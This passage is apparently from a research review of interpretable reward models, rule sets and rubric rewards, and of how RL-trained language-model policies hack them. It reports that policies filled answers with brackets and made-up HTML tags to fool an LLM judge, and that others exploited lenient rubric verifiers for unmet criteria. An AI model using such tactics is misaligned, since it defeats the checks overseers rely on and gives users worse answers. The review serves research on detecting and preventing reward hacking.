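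The table also shows that the descriptions are loose. GPT-4o found no clear deviations from the ethical theme in feature 60427, although one of the three printed passages only tells the user to "feel free to ask" for more. A policy might therefore raise its reward by ending every answer with that line. SARM could be especially vulnerable to this, because it calculates the reward from the activations at the last token. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a policy could exploit the feature this way.

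They did test whether editing a weight changes the model's preferences as intended. Using the safety questions in one benchmark, they found the feature whose activation was most closely associated with the preferred answers. They multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the good answers to safety questions but hardly moved for everything else, including the bad answers to the same questions.

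The edit can't change the score of an answer that doesn't activate the feature, so the second result mainly shows that the feature was seldom active elsewhere. It also suggests that the feature doesn't respond to the topic of safety alone, since such a feature would have raised the scores of the bad answers too. But the evidence is a plot of score distributions for one feature, chosen because it looked promising. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the edit made the model more accurate.

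### Accuracy against opaque models

Making these models readable did not reduce their accuracy. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test whether a reward model gives the best of several answers the highest score. The table compares each readable model with a closely related opaque one. The ArmoRM row includes an extra category of questions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Readable model | Opaque model | Benchmark | Readable | Opaque |
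|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | The reward model it started from | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Li's tree, 27B | Skywork 27B | RewardBench | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Li's tree, 8B | Skywork 8B | RewardBench | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| SARM, 4.3B | Skywork 8B | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The gains may have little to do with readability. ArmoRM and Li's trees learned from extra ratings, and ArmoRM also learned from new comparisons on mathematics and code. Most of ArmoRM's advantage came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1), while on easy chat questions it did slightly worse than the model it started from. Wang and colleagues don't report its accuracy without the prompt-dependent weights or the verbosity correction, so it's unclear what either adds.

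SARM has a better control experiment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features seem to help. The smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, below ArmoRM's 66.5 on the same benchmark.

### From claims about hacking to trained policies

Wang and colleagues present interpretability as a way to prevent reward hacking. They argue that a reader who could see that 60% of a score came from length and 40% from helpfulness could shift all the weight to helpfulness. Li hopes that decision trees will help detect misalignment, and Zhang and colleagues claim "superior alignment performance" for SARM. But all three tested only how well their reward models agree with labelled preferences. None trained a policy against their reward model, so none observed whether reward hacking became rarer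 or easier to notice. High accuracy is weak evidence of either, as Tien and colleagues' experiments with robots showed.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design. It selects 128 sparse features that are more often active in preferred answers and 128 more often active in rejected ones, then measures how strongly an answer's activations point in each feature's direction. A small neural network turns the 256 measurements into a score, so the final step is no longer readable. Liu and colleagues had the policy write pairs of answers, one intended to be better, and discarded any pair that SparseRM ranked the other way. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

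Policies trained on filtered pairs did better on tests of truthfulness and safety than policies trained on unfiltered ones. These tests did not depend on SparseRM's scores, so they are more informative than an accuracy figure. But the experiment is only a mild test of reward hacking, because the policy was not trained to maximise the score directly. The safety test also measured only whether the policy gave a higher probability to the better of two prepared answers, and did not assess answers the policy wrote. Liu and colleagues reported the best of five rounds of training, which would hide the late decline that reward hacking tends to cause.

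*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on combined pairs of ArmoRM's attributes, such as honesty and safety. It then evaluated the policies on five ArmoRM attributes, three of which were not used in training. This is a sensible way to test whether a policy copes with new preferences, but it can't detect hacking of ArmoRM. ArmoRM computes all 19 attribute scores from the same activations, so an answer that gets an undeservedly high score on one attribute may also get one on the others.

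Measuring a policy independently of its reward model's scores requires human judgments or a separate check of the answers. For its *preference proxy evaluations*, LMArena, which ranks chatbots by public vote, used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. Ranking finished reward models this way can't isolate the effect of readability, because the models also differ in size and training data. The answers available for training all came from the original model, 16 per prompt, which leaves little room for a policy to discover an unusual exploit.

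### Where the explanation stops

The main objection to all these designs is that their explanations end at quantities the network has learned, which can be wrong in the same ways as a score. For example, a network might learn to predict correctness from data in which correct answers tend to be longer, and add 0.01 to its prediction for every word. The final step would then be "reward = correctness". The word bonus, which was visible in the original formula, would be hidden inside the correctness term, and a policy could still earn it by writing longer answers.

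An ordinary neural reward model usually also computes its score as a weighted sum, using the activations in its last layer. ArmoRM and SARM add names for the terms, so their explanations are only as accurate as the names. ArmoRM's names are better supported because each attribute's score was trained to match ratings of that attribute. GPT-4o generated SARM's names from a few passages, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

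A reward model can also have a fault that none of its named attributes describes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested ArmoRM and the opaque 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on pairs of answers that differed in style. ArmoRM scored confident and heavily formatted answers higher, while Skywork scored them lower. None of ArmoRM's 19 attributes refers to confidence or formatting, so any such bias must work through attributes named for other qualities. Nadaf used only two pairs for each style, so the results suggest a problem, but two pairs are far too few to establish one. Length had little effect on ArmoRM's scores, as its designers intended, although that result rests on three pairs.

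Tracing a score further back into the network is difficult. Nadaf split scores into the contributions of 64 internal components, then swapped each component's activations between a better and a worse answer to see how much the score changed. In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer contributed 5.60 points, but swapping it barely changed the score, whereas swapping one in the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Across three examples per model, a component's contribution did not predict the effect of swapping it. The final weighted sum is exact, but it doesn't show which part of the network caused an error.

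Defenders of these models can reply that a named part is easier to watch and adjust than an unnamed one. Suppose a policy's average ArmoRM score rises by 0.05 during training, and code complexity accounts for 0.04 of this on prompts unrelated to code. An engineer who sees this breakdown has good reason to inspect the answers, whereas a single opaque score would show only an improvement.

Monitoring is less helpful when the inflated attribute is one that should rise. If a policy learns to sound correct, predicted correctness goes up and the training run looks like a success. Because the attributes are named, people can check the predictions by rating a sample of the policy's latest answers for correctness. For the list of synonyms, people gave 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on the five HelpSteer attributes, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. If the predictions diverged from people's ratings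 as training went on, this would show which attribute the policy was exploiting. SARM's features have no such ratings to compare with, but people could at least check whether the answers that activate a feature fit its description.

Reweighting works best when a component contains only the fault. An engineer could cut the weight of feature 60427 to stop rewarding invitations to ask more questions, but this would also reduce the reward for respecting someone's privacy, which activates the same feature. Nadaf also leaves open whether a reward model edited to stop rewarding verbosity in a probe would stop rewarding it in a policy trained against that model.

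## Rule sets extracted from preferences

SARM's features are named only after training, so the names may not fit. A rule set avoids this problem by defining each feature in words first. Each rule describes something a good answer does, and a verifier, usually a language model, checks whether a given answer does it. Researchers wrote the first rules by hand. AutoRule, a later paper, extracts them from preference data and reports less reward hacking as a result.

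### Rules written by hand

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) is an early example. Its researchers wrote rules of conduct, asked people to label conversations that broke them, and trained a reward model to detect violations. Sparrow learned from both this model and an ordinary preference reward, and broke the rules less often. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that people labelled more than 14,000 conversations.

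Their own method, developed at OpenAI, needs far fewer labels. They divide a safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. If φᵢ is one of these probabilities and wᵢ its weight, the reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

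where R_rm is the score from an opaque reward model trained only on helpfulness. (Some of the φᵢ combine several propositions, for example into the probability that an answer is ideal.) To fit the weights, an algorithm uses synthetic answers that the rules have already ranked. For each pair with a better answer a and a worse answer b, it tries to reduce the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\bigr)$$

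which is zero once a leads by at least 1. Suppose the opaque model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a judgmental one 1.5. A weight of −1.5 on the judgmental proposition lowers the second score to 0 and removes the loss. If the opaque model had already given the judgmental refusal −0.5, a weight of 0 would have been enough. The weights are therefore corrections to a particular opaque model, and a reader who took a weight of 0 to mean that judgmental language doesn't matter would be wrong.

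Before training any policy, Mu and colleagues scored some held-out answers. The helpfulness model did not separate ideal refusals from bad ones, or even from answers with forbidden content, but the combined reward ranked all three correctly. The researchers therefore found a serious flaw in the opaque helpfulness model in time to fix it. However, they found it by scoring examples, which works on any reward.

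The study has better evidence that rules make a reward easier to repair. Adding rules to a reward model that had made policies overcautious reduced needless refusals by 16%. Mu and colleagues also trained a policy on human safety data cut down to 518 labelled answers, the same number they had used to tune the rule method's prompts. This policy did slightly worse than the rule-trained one at both avoiding unsafe content and answering harmless requests. The comparison is rough, because different people labelled the two sets and the rule method also used about 27,000 synthetic answers.

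In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports using rules instead of neural reward models to train its reasoning models on mathematics, code and logic. The company had seen policies hack neural reward models in large-scale training, and retraining those models takes computing power and complicates the process. Instead, a program compared the final answer with a known one or ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward, weighted equally with the one for correctness, for putting its reasoning between set tags.

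DeepSeek had no such program for general conversation, so it used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking.

### How AutoRule finds its rules

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025; not the Wang and Xiong who worked on ArmoRM) extend rule-based rewards to conversation without hand-written rules. They took 256 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, where a language model had chosen the preferred answer. For each pair, they told DeepSeek-R1 which answer had won and asked it to explain why. They kept the reasoning that R1 writes out before its final explanation.

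R1 then went through each piece of reasoning and listed any statements that could serve as objective rules. Finally, it merged duplicates and near-duplicates, which typically left 1–2% of the original list. The result was 25 rules, so R1 must have proposed roughly 5 to 10 per pair. These are six of them in shortened form:

| Rule | Agreement with preferences |
|---|---|
| Check the answer against the given context and don't extrapolate | 85.5% |
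| Cover ethical and legal issues, and suggest professional advice where relevant | 80.9% |
| Anticipate the user's needs with comprehensive detail | 78.6% |
| Indicate confidence and admit uncertainty where appropriate | 74.8% |
| Remove redundancy and keep to the question | 67.4% |
| Balance thoroughness with brevity | 66.6% |

Agreement is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer satisfied the rule, counting only pairs where exactly one answer did. The two rules about brevity have the lowest agreement of the 25.

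Reading this list before training could reveal possible problems. Several rules reward more content, such as comprehensive detail, examples or explanations of underlying mechanisms, and only two reward less, so a policy trained on the list might write longer answers. The rule about confidence is also worth checking, because Wang and Xiong excluded answers containing the word "confidence" from the policy's training data. The rule may reflect an oddity of the dataset rather than what users want.

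The rules may also fail to match the real reasons for the preferences. R1 was given the winner and asked to explain another model's choice, so its reasoning is post hoc. In an example about zoos from Wang and Xiong, the losing answer opens with a question. R1 first writes that this "might be engaging" and later counts it against the answer as less formal. It could presumably have defended the opposite verdict. A rule may therefore reflect causal confusion even if it agrees with three-quarters of the preferences.

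### From verdicts to a reward

During training, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acts as the verifier. It judges each answer against each rule separately and replies yes or no. A rule that isn't relevant to the task counts as satisfied. If sᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and K is the number of rules, the reward is

$$r = r_\theta + 10 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i - 7.5$$

where r_θ is the score from an ordinary neural reward model. The algorithm also subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With 25 rules, each is worth 0.4. An answer that satisfies 20 of them gets 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 from the rules, and one that satisfies 15 gets −1.5.

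Wang and Xiong argue that a yes-or-no verdict is simpler than a graded score, so the verifier makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. To test how stable the verdicts were, they sampled each one 100 times. On average, 83.6% of the replies matched the majority, compared with about 54% for random guessing, so the verifier was fairly consistent. But the test did not measure how often the verdicts were right, and a verifier that always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy would also be consistent.

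The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces or discourages each answer according to its advantage over the other answers to the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Wang and Xiong sampled only two answers per prompt, so the advantages depend only on which answer scores higher. Rewards of 5 and 3 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 4.1 and 4.0.

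The rules can therefore reverse the neural reward model's ranking of two answers, but only if one answer satisfies more rules than the other. Suppose the neural model scores a padded answer 0.6 higher than a plain one. If the plain answer satisfies two more rules, it gains 0.8 and wins. If both satisfy the same number, the padded answer wins, as it would have without any rules. Multiplying the rule score by 10 makes such reversals much more common. Without it, each rule would add only 0.04, and the plain answer would need to satisfy at least 16 more rules to win.

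### Two passes through the data

To test for reward hacking, Wang and Xiong trained four policies for two passes through the data instead of the usual one. All four used the same neural reward model. The first used plain GRPO, the second added a penalty for long answers, the third used settings chosen to limit length, which they call length control, and the fourth used AutoRule.

They evaluated each policy every two steps on 128 UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4o to judge its answers against the starting model's. They also used 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

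On UltraFeedback, the four policies did about equally well at first. After step 52, plain GRPO and GRPO with the length penalty declined, while AutoRule and the length-controlled policy held steady. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule led all three baselines throughout and finished about 5 percentage points ahead. The training set has about 33,000 prompts and each batch has 1,024, so one pass probably takes about 32 steps, and the decline on UltraFeedback would have begun during the second pass.

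This test ran long enough for some of the policies to get worse. AutoRule used the same learning rate and drift penalty as plain GRPO, so gentler training does not explain its stability. Gentler training may explain the stability of the length-controlled policy, which had a drift penalty five times as large and a learning rate 40% lower. Wang and Xiong conclude that length control prevents hacking only on familiar prompts, while AutoRule also prevents it on unfamiliar ones.

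The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With 128 prompts and a true win rate of 20%, chance can move the measured rate by about 7 points either way. A lead that persists over many checkpoints is more convincing than a single result, but successive checkpoints of one run are similar, and there was only one run of each kind. Language models also supplied the preferences, the verdicts and the final evaluation, so the test might have counted it as an improvement if a policy had learned to write in a way that language models overrate.

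### What produced the gain

AutoRule prompted its verifier to say yes only if an answer satisfied the rule and did so concisely, so a long-winded answer could fail every rule that applied to it. If 12 rules applied, it could lose 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 points. The length-penalty baseline, which had a target of 300 tokens (words or word fragments), deducted only 0.5 points from a 600-token answer.

AutoRule thus contained a potentially much larger length penalty than the baseline designed to have one, and readers could discover this only by reading the verifier's prompt as well as the list of rules. The instruction in that prompt also makes the scores for individual rules harder to interpret. Wang and Xiong report that the scores for all 25 rules rose during training, but they might all have risen if the policy had merely become more concise.

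Two further runs removed parts of the method, and another used rules extracted from R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4:

| Training | UltraFeedback win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| GRPO with length control | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
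| AutoRule, no conciseness instruction | 74.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| AutoRule, no conciseness instruction or scaling | 75.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AutoRule, rules from final explanations | 75.9% | 19.7% | 16.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the two reduced runs. Comparing the full AutoRule row in their table with the same row elsewhere in the paper shows that the table swaps the AlpacaEval column headings. The main text also implies that one run kept the conciseness instruction and lost only the scaling. The names above follow the table and the paper's list of computing times, which agree with each other. Under either description, neither run reached the best baseline's 16.8% on the length-controlled measure, and both did slightly worse than plain GRPO on UltraFeedback.

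If the names are right, AutoRule without the conciseness instruction lost its lead on the length-controlled measure, but its uncorrected win rate rose from 18.6% to 21.6%. Longer answers would produce this pattern, and the list of rules gave some reason to expect longer answers. The last row also suggests that the exact rules were not decisive, because the policy trained on a different list of 30 rules, extracted from R1's final explanations, still beat every baseline on the length-controlled measure.

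At least four features of AutoRule could have produced the gain, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Run that would test it |
|---|---|
| What the rules say | Replace them with a general question about quality, and keep everything else |
| Yes-or-no scoring | Have the verifier grade each rule from 1 to 10 |
| Mixing two rewards | Add a second neural reward model instead of the rules |
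| The conciseness instruction | Add only a verdict on conciseness, with the same total weight |

Wang and Xiong ran none of these, nor did they train on the rules without the neural reward. When Mu and colleagues removed their neural reward from safety prompts, the policy refused harmless requests only slightly more often. Hand-written rules can therefore provide most of the useful training signal in a narrow domain, but this is only weak evidence about AutoRule's more general rules.

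The conciseness instruction has the strongest support of the four, but the reduced runs can't show that it prevented reward hacking. They evidently stopped after one pass, since they took 15 and 16 hours of computing time, compared with 15 for one pass of full AutoRule and 38 for two. Nobody knows whether AutoRule without the instruction would also have declined after step 52.

Readability could not have affected these runs directly, so it is not among the four. The policy received only a number, and it would have learned the same thing if the rules had been in a language none of the researchers could read. Readability helps only if someone reads the rules and acts on what they find, for example by deleting the one about confidence. Wang and Xiong don't report doing this. Their result is evidence that this kind of reward may be harder to exploit, but a similar reward that nobody could read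 might have done just as well.

### The same criterion with a program or a judge

A more recent study used both kinds of check, a program like DeepSeek's and a language model like AutoRule's verifier, on the same task. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a program rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. In others, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the problem, the true answer and the policy's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. These are the shares of test problems the policies solved:

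| Policy and reward | Before training | No safeguard | Drift penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, policies trained on the judge quickly learned to hack it. They filled their answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. The larger policy was far worse after training than before.

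Both rewards have the same easily understood aim, a correct answer, so the large gap between them must come mainly from how each one checks for it. DeepSeek's experience with exact checks is a poor reason to expect AutoRule to resist hacking, because AutoRule relies on a language model's verdicts. AutoRule's verifier may still be harder to fool than this judge, since it is about five times as large and gives 25 separate verdicts instead of one score.

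Ackermann and colleagues report that policies also exploited the program's reward, though much less. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on formatting, which is easier to learn than mathematics, and solved fewer problems than it did with gradient regularisation. They call this a kind of reward hacking even though neither part of the reward could be hacked alone. A reader could have seen the risk in the formula, because a wrong answer in the right format still earns some reward.

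Their other example is less convincing. On a harder set of problems, a policy trained without a safeguard kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They describe this as hacking by focusing on easy questions. But accuracy also fell in the three groups of intermediate difficulty, so the policy was also losing proxy reward on these test questions. Unstable training or overfitting would explain these results at least as well.

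Gradient regularisation, the safeguard they propose, leaves the reward unchanged but penalises the policy when a small change in its parameters would sharply change the reward. The rationale is that hacks often produce such sharp changes, as when an odd tag turns a low score into a high one without improving the answer. The method also helped with neural reward models trained on preferences. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the win rate against reference answers from 20.6% to 29.2%. The win rate was 27.6% with a drift penalty and 21.7% with no safeguard.

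The gains with the judge are much larger than AutoRule's, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. The judge reduced hacking considerably without making the reward more readable, so a rule set should have to beat both this kind of safeguard and plain GRPO.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour a region where the reward is wrong but flat, and could even cause hacking there. They did not encounter such a reward, but some reward trees seem to fit the description. In FoodLava, the highest-reward leaf gave the same reward at the food and just short of it, so a policy that stopped early was in a flat region. A person could find that fault by comparing the leaf's boundary with the food's position, but a penalty on steep gradients would give the policy no reason to leave.

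## Rubric rewards exploited during training

AutoRule scored every answer against the same 25 rules. Rubric-based training gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, so the criteria for a medical question can specify the right drug and dose. A language model again verifies whether the answer meets them. People can read every criterion, weight and verdict, but policies have still exploited these rewards. Some received credit for criteria they had not met, and some met more of the criteria while giving worse answers.

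### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual formula. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and sⱼ the verifier's verdict on it, again 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

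The table applies this rubric to two invented answers. The full-dose answer works through the formula, calls the acidosis severe and recommends all 780 mEq. The cautious answer says only to start with about 150 mEq as a partial correction, because correcting faster is dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, strict verifier | Full dose, lenient verifier | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
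| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the reduced dose | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 8/22 = 0.36 | 13/22 = 0.59 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

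The full-dose answer meets only half of two criteria. It shows the calculation but no reduced dose, and mentions severity but not caution. A strict verifier rejects both and ranks the dangerous answer last. A lenient one accepts both and ranks it first. (The rubric also deducts a point for ignoring the risk of overcorrection, which changes neither ranking.)

Gunjal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on such rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a policy trained on a single rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%.

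These results are good evidence that rubrics can improve training, but we can learn little from them about reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to fool it in training would also have got undeserved credit in the evaluation. In the best version, the verifier saw the entire rubric and gave one overall score, which a reader can't trace back to individual criteria. Adding up scores for each criterion makes that possible, but it did somewhat worse.

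### Two verifiers and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had stronger models grade the same answers, to check whether the answers had really improved or had only fooled the verifier. Both this work and that of Gunjal and colleagues come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically written rubrics. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise had the same settings. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers from copies of the policy saved at successive checkpoints, but its verdicts never affected training.

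Before training, the researchers compared the verifiers with the panel's majority on answers from the original model. These are the errors as a share of all verdicts:

| Verifier | Medicine, wrongly accepted | Medicine, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly accepted | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both verifiers erred mainly by accepting criteria that the response had not met. A policy can exploit such errors to gain reward, whereas wrongly rejecting a criterion only withholds reward the policy deserved. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, finds the same tendency in rubric verifiers generally.

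The panel stands in for human experts, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong verifier did as well as the panel's members, with 80.2 and 80.1. The panel is therefore probably right more often than not when it disagrees with the weak verifier, but there is much less reason to trust it when it disagrees with the strong one.

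### Credit that the whole panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues measure exploitation by looking at what the policy has gained. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier rejected it at an earlier checkpoint and accepts it now. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. If N is the set of newly credited criteria over all prompts, and Jⱼ is 1 when the whole panel rejects criterion j and 0 otherwise, the rate is

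$$E = \frac{\sum_{j \in N} w_j\, J_j}{\sum_{j \in N} w_j}$$

Suppose at an earlier checkpoint the policy got credit only for applying the bicarbonate formula. It now writes the full-dose answer, and the lenient verifier newly credits the calculation (3), the patient's values (3) and the remark on severity (2). If the whole panel rejects the calculation and the remark on severity, the rate is (3 + 2)/8 = 62.5%. If one member accepts the remark on severity, the rate falls to 3/8 = 37.5%. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion therefore makes the measure conservative.

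| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong verifier | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The starting rates mostly reflect the verifiers' ordinary mistakes, because the policies had had little time to learn to exploit them. The increases are better evidence of exploitation. By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel judged the answers had not met.

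A rising rate can also have a more innocent cause. Once a policy has learned the criteria it can honestly meet, few correct credits are left to gain, and random errors make up more of the new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore needed evidence that the answers themselves got worse, and HealthBench provides some. They used a fixed set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
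|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-verifier policy peaked at step 200 and then declined, while its training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its peak gain, though the scores they print give 19%. Exploitation in the second half of training therefore reversed some of the policy's improvement but left it well above where it started. The strong-verifier policy kept nearly all of its gain.

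The researchers repeated the medical run, with the same weak verifier, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates climbed by about 25 percentage points. They did only one run of each kind, so the study can't show how much these results vary by chance.

Later experiments found steeper declines. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained newer Qwen3 models with the same weak verifier and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. On hard medical questions, the weak verifier's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy climbed to 72%, while Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Every science answer late in training reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of that drop.

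All of these comparisons depend on one language model being a better judge than another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this by using tasks that a program can check exactly. It trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on deliberately degraded versions of the program, while the exact version scored every answer. The policy exploited one over-lenient version, earning lower true reward in every repeated run than when trained on the exact program, and it exploited another even more.

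The panel's mistakes could make the measured exploitation rate too high or too low. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies trained on verifiers that reason before answering also learned to fool the stronger judge. If Mahmoud and colleagues' policies did this, the panel would have marked some unmet criteria as met, and the true rates would be higher.

### How the verifiers went wrong

Because the verifier rules on each criterion separately, investigators can look up exactly which credit was false and what reason the verifier gave for it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 53,447 cases in which the whole panel rejected a credited criterion. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the verifier had failed to enforce, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. A smaller model sorted the sentences. The errors were mainly of three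 kinds:

| Error | What the verifier accepts | Example from the bicarbonate rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | An answer that meets one part of a requirement, or lists fewer items than it asks for | The answer shows the calculation but never notes the reduced dose |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | A claim the answer never states, or a claim without the reason the criterion asks for | The answer recommends 150 mEq, and the verifier assumes the reason for a partial correction |
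| Imprecise matching | A related idea, or anything on the right topic | The answer says severe acidosis needs urgent treatment, where the criterion asks for caution |

(The examples are illustrations, not cases from the study.)

Partial credit was a problem even though the verifier's instructions said to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them. Anyone who read those instructions would have thought the reward was better than it was, just as a reader of AutoRule's list would have missed its length penalty.

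Engineers could use this sorting to revise criteria before training. They could split criteria that join two requirements with "and", which are easy to spot, and specify when a criterion needs an explicit statement. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether such edits would have reduced exploitation. Their diagnoses also assume that the panel was right, because GPT-5.4, which made them, belongs to the panel and was asked why the verifier had been fooled.

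### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They give the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write an answer. They then calculate how probable the policy finds that answer with the rubric in view and how probable it finds it with the prompt alone. If ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability the policy gives to each token, the gap is

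$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

If the value is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training then raises the first value to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap becomes −0.2. A gap near zero means that the policy writes roughly the same thing without the rubric as it would with it.

The rubric-guided answers are a useful standard for comparison because the panel rates them highly. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, but only 0.25 when it couldn't. The rubric-guided scores stayed high during training with the weak verifier, so a shrinking gap was not due to the rubric-guided answers getting worse.

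In the medical runs with the weak verifier, the gap came closest to zero at almost the same time as the panel's score peaked:

| Policy size | Step where the gap was smallest | Step where the panel's score peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the end of training, where the training reward was highest. Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Longer answers do not seem to explain this, because answers lengthened most with the weak verifier, where the gap stopped shrinking.

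The amounts involved are small, but the method takes little compute and needs no second verifier. Its main weakness is that it relies on the rubric being correct. In both runs with the strong verifier, the gap and the panel's score were best near the final checkpoint, so the gap gave no reason to stop early. Yet when the same three panel models judged without the rubric, they usually preferred the starting model to the final medical policy.

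### Better scores for worse answers

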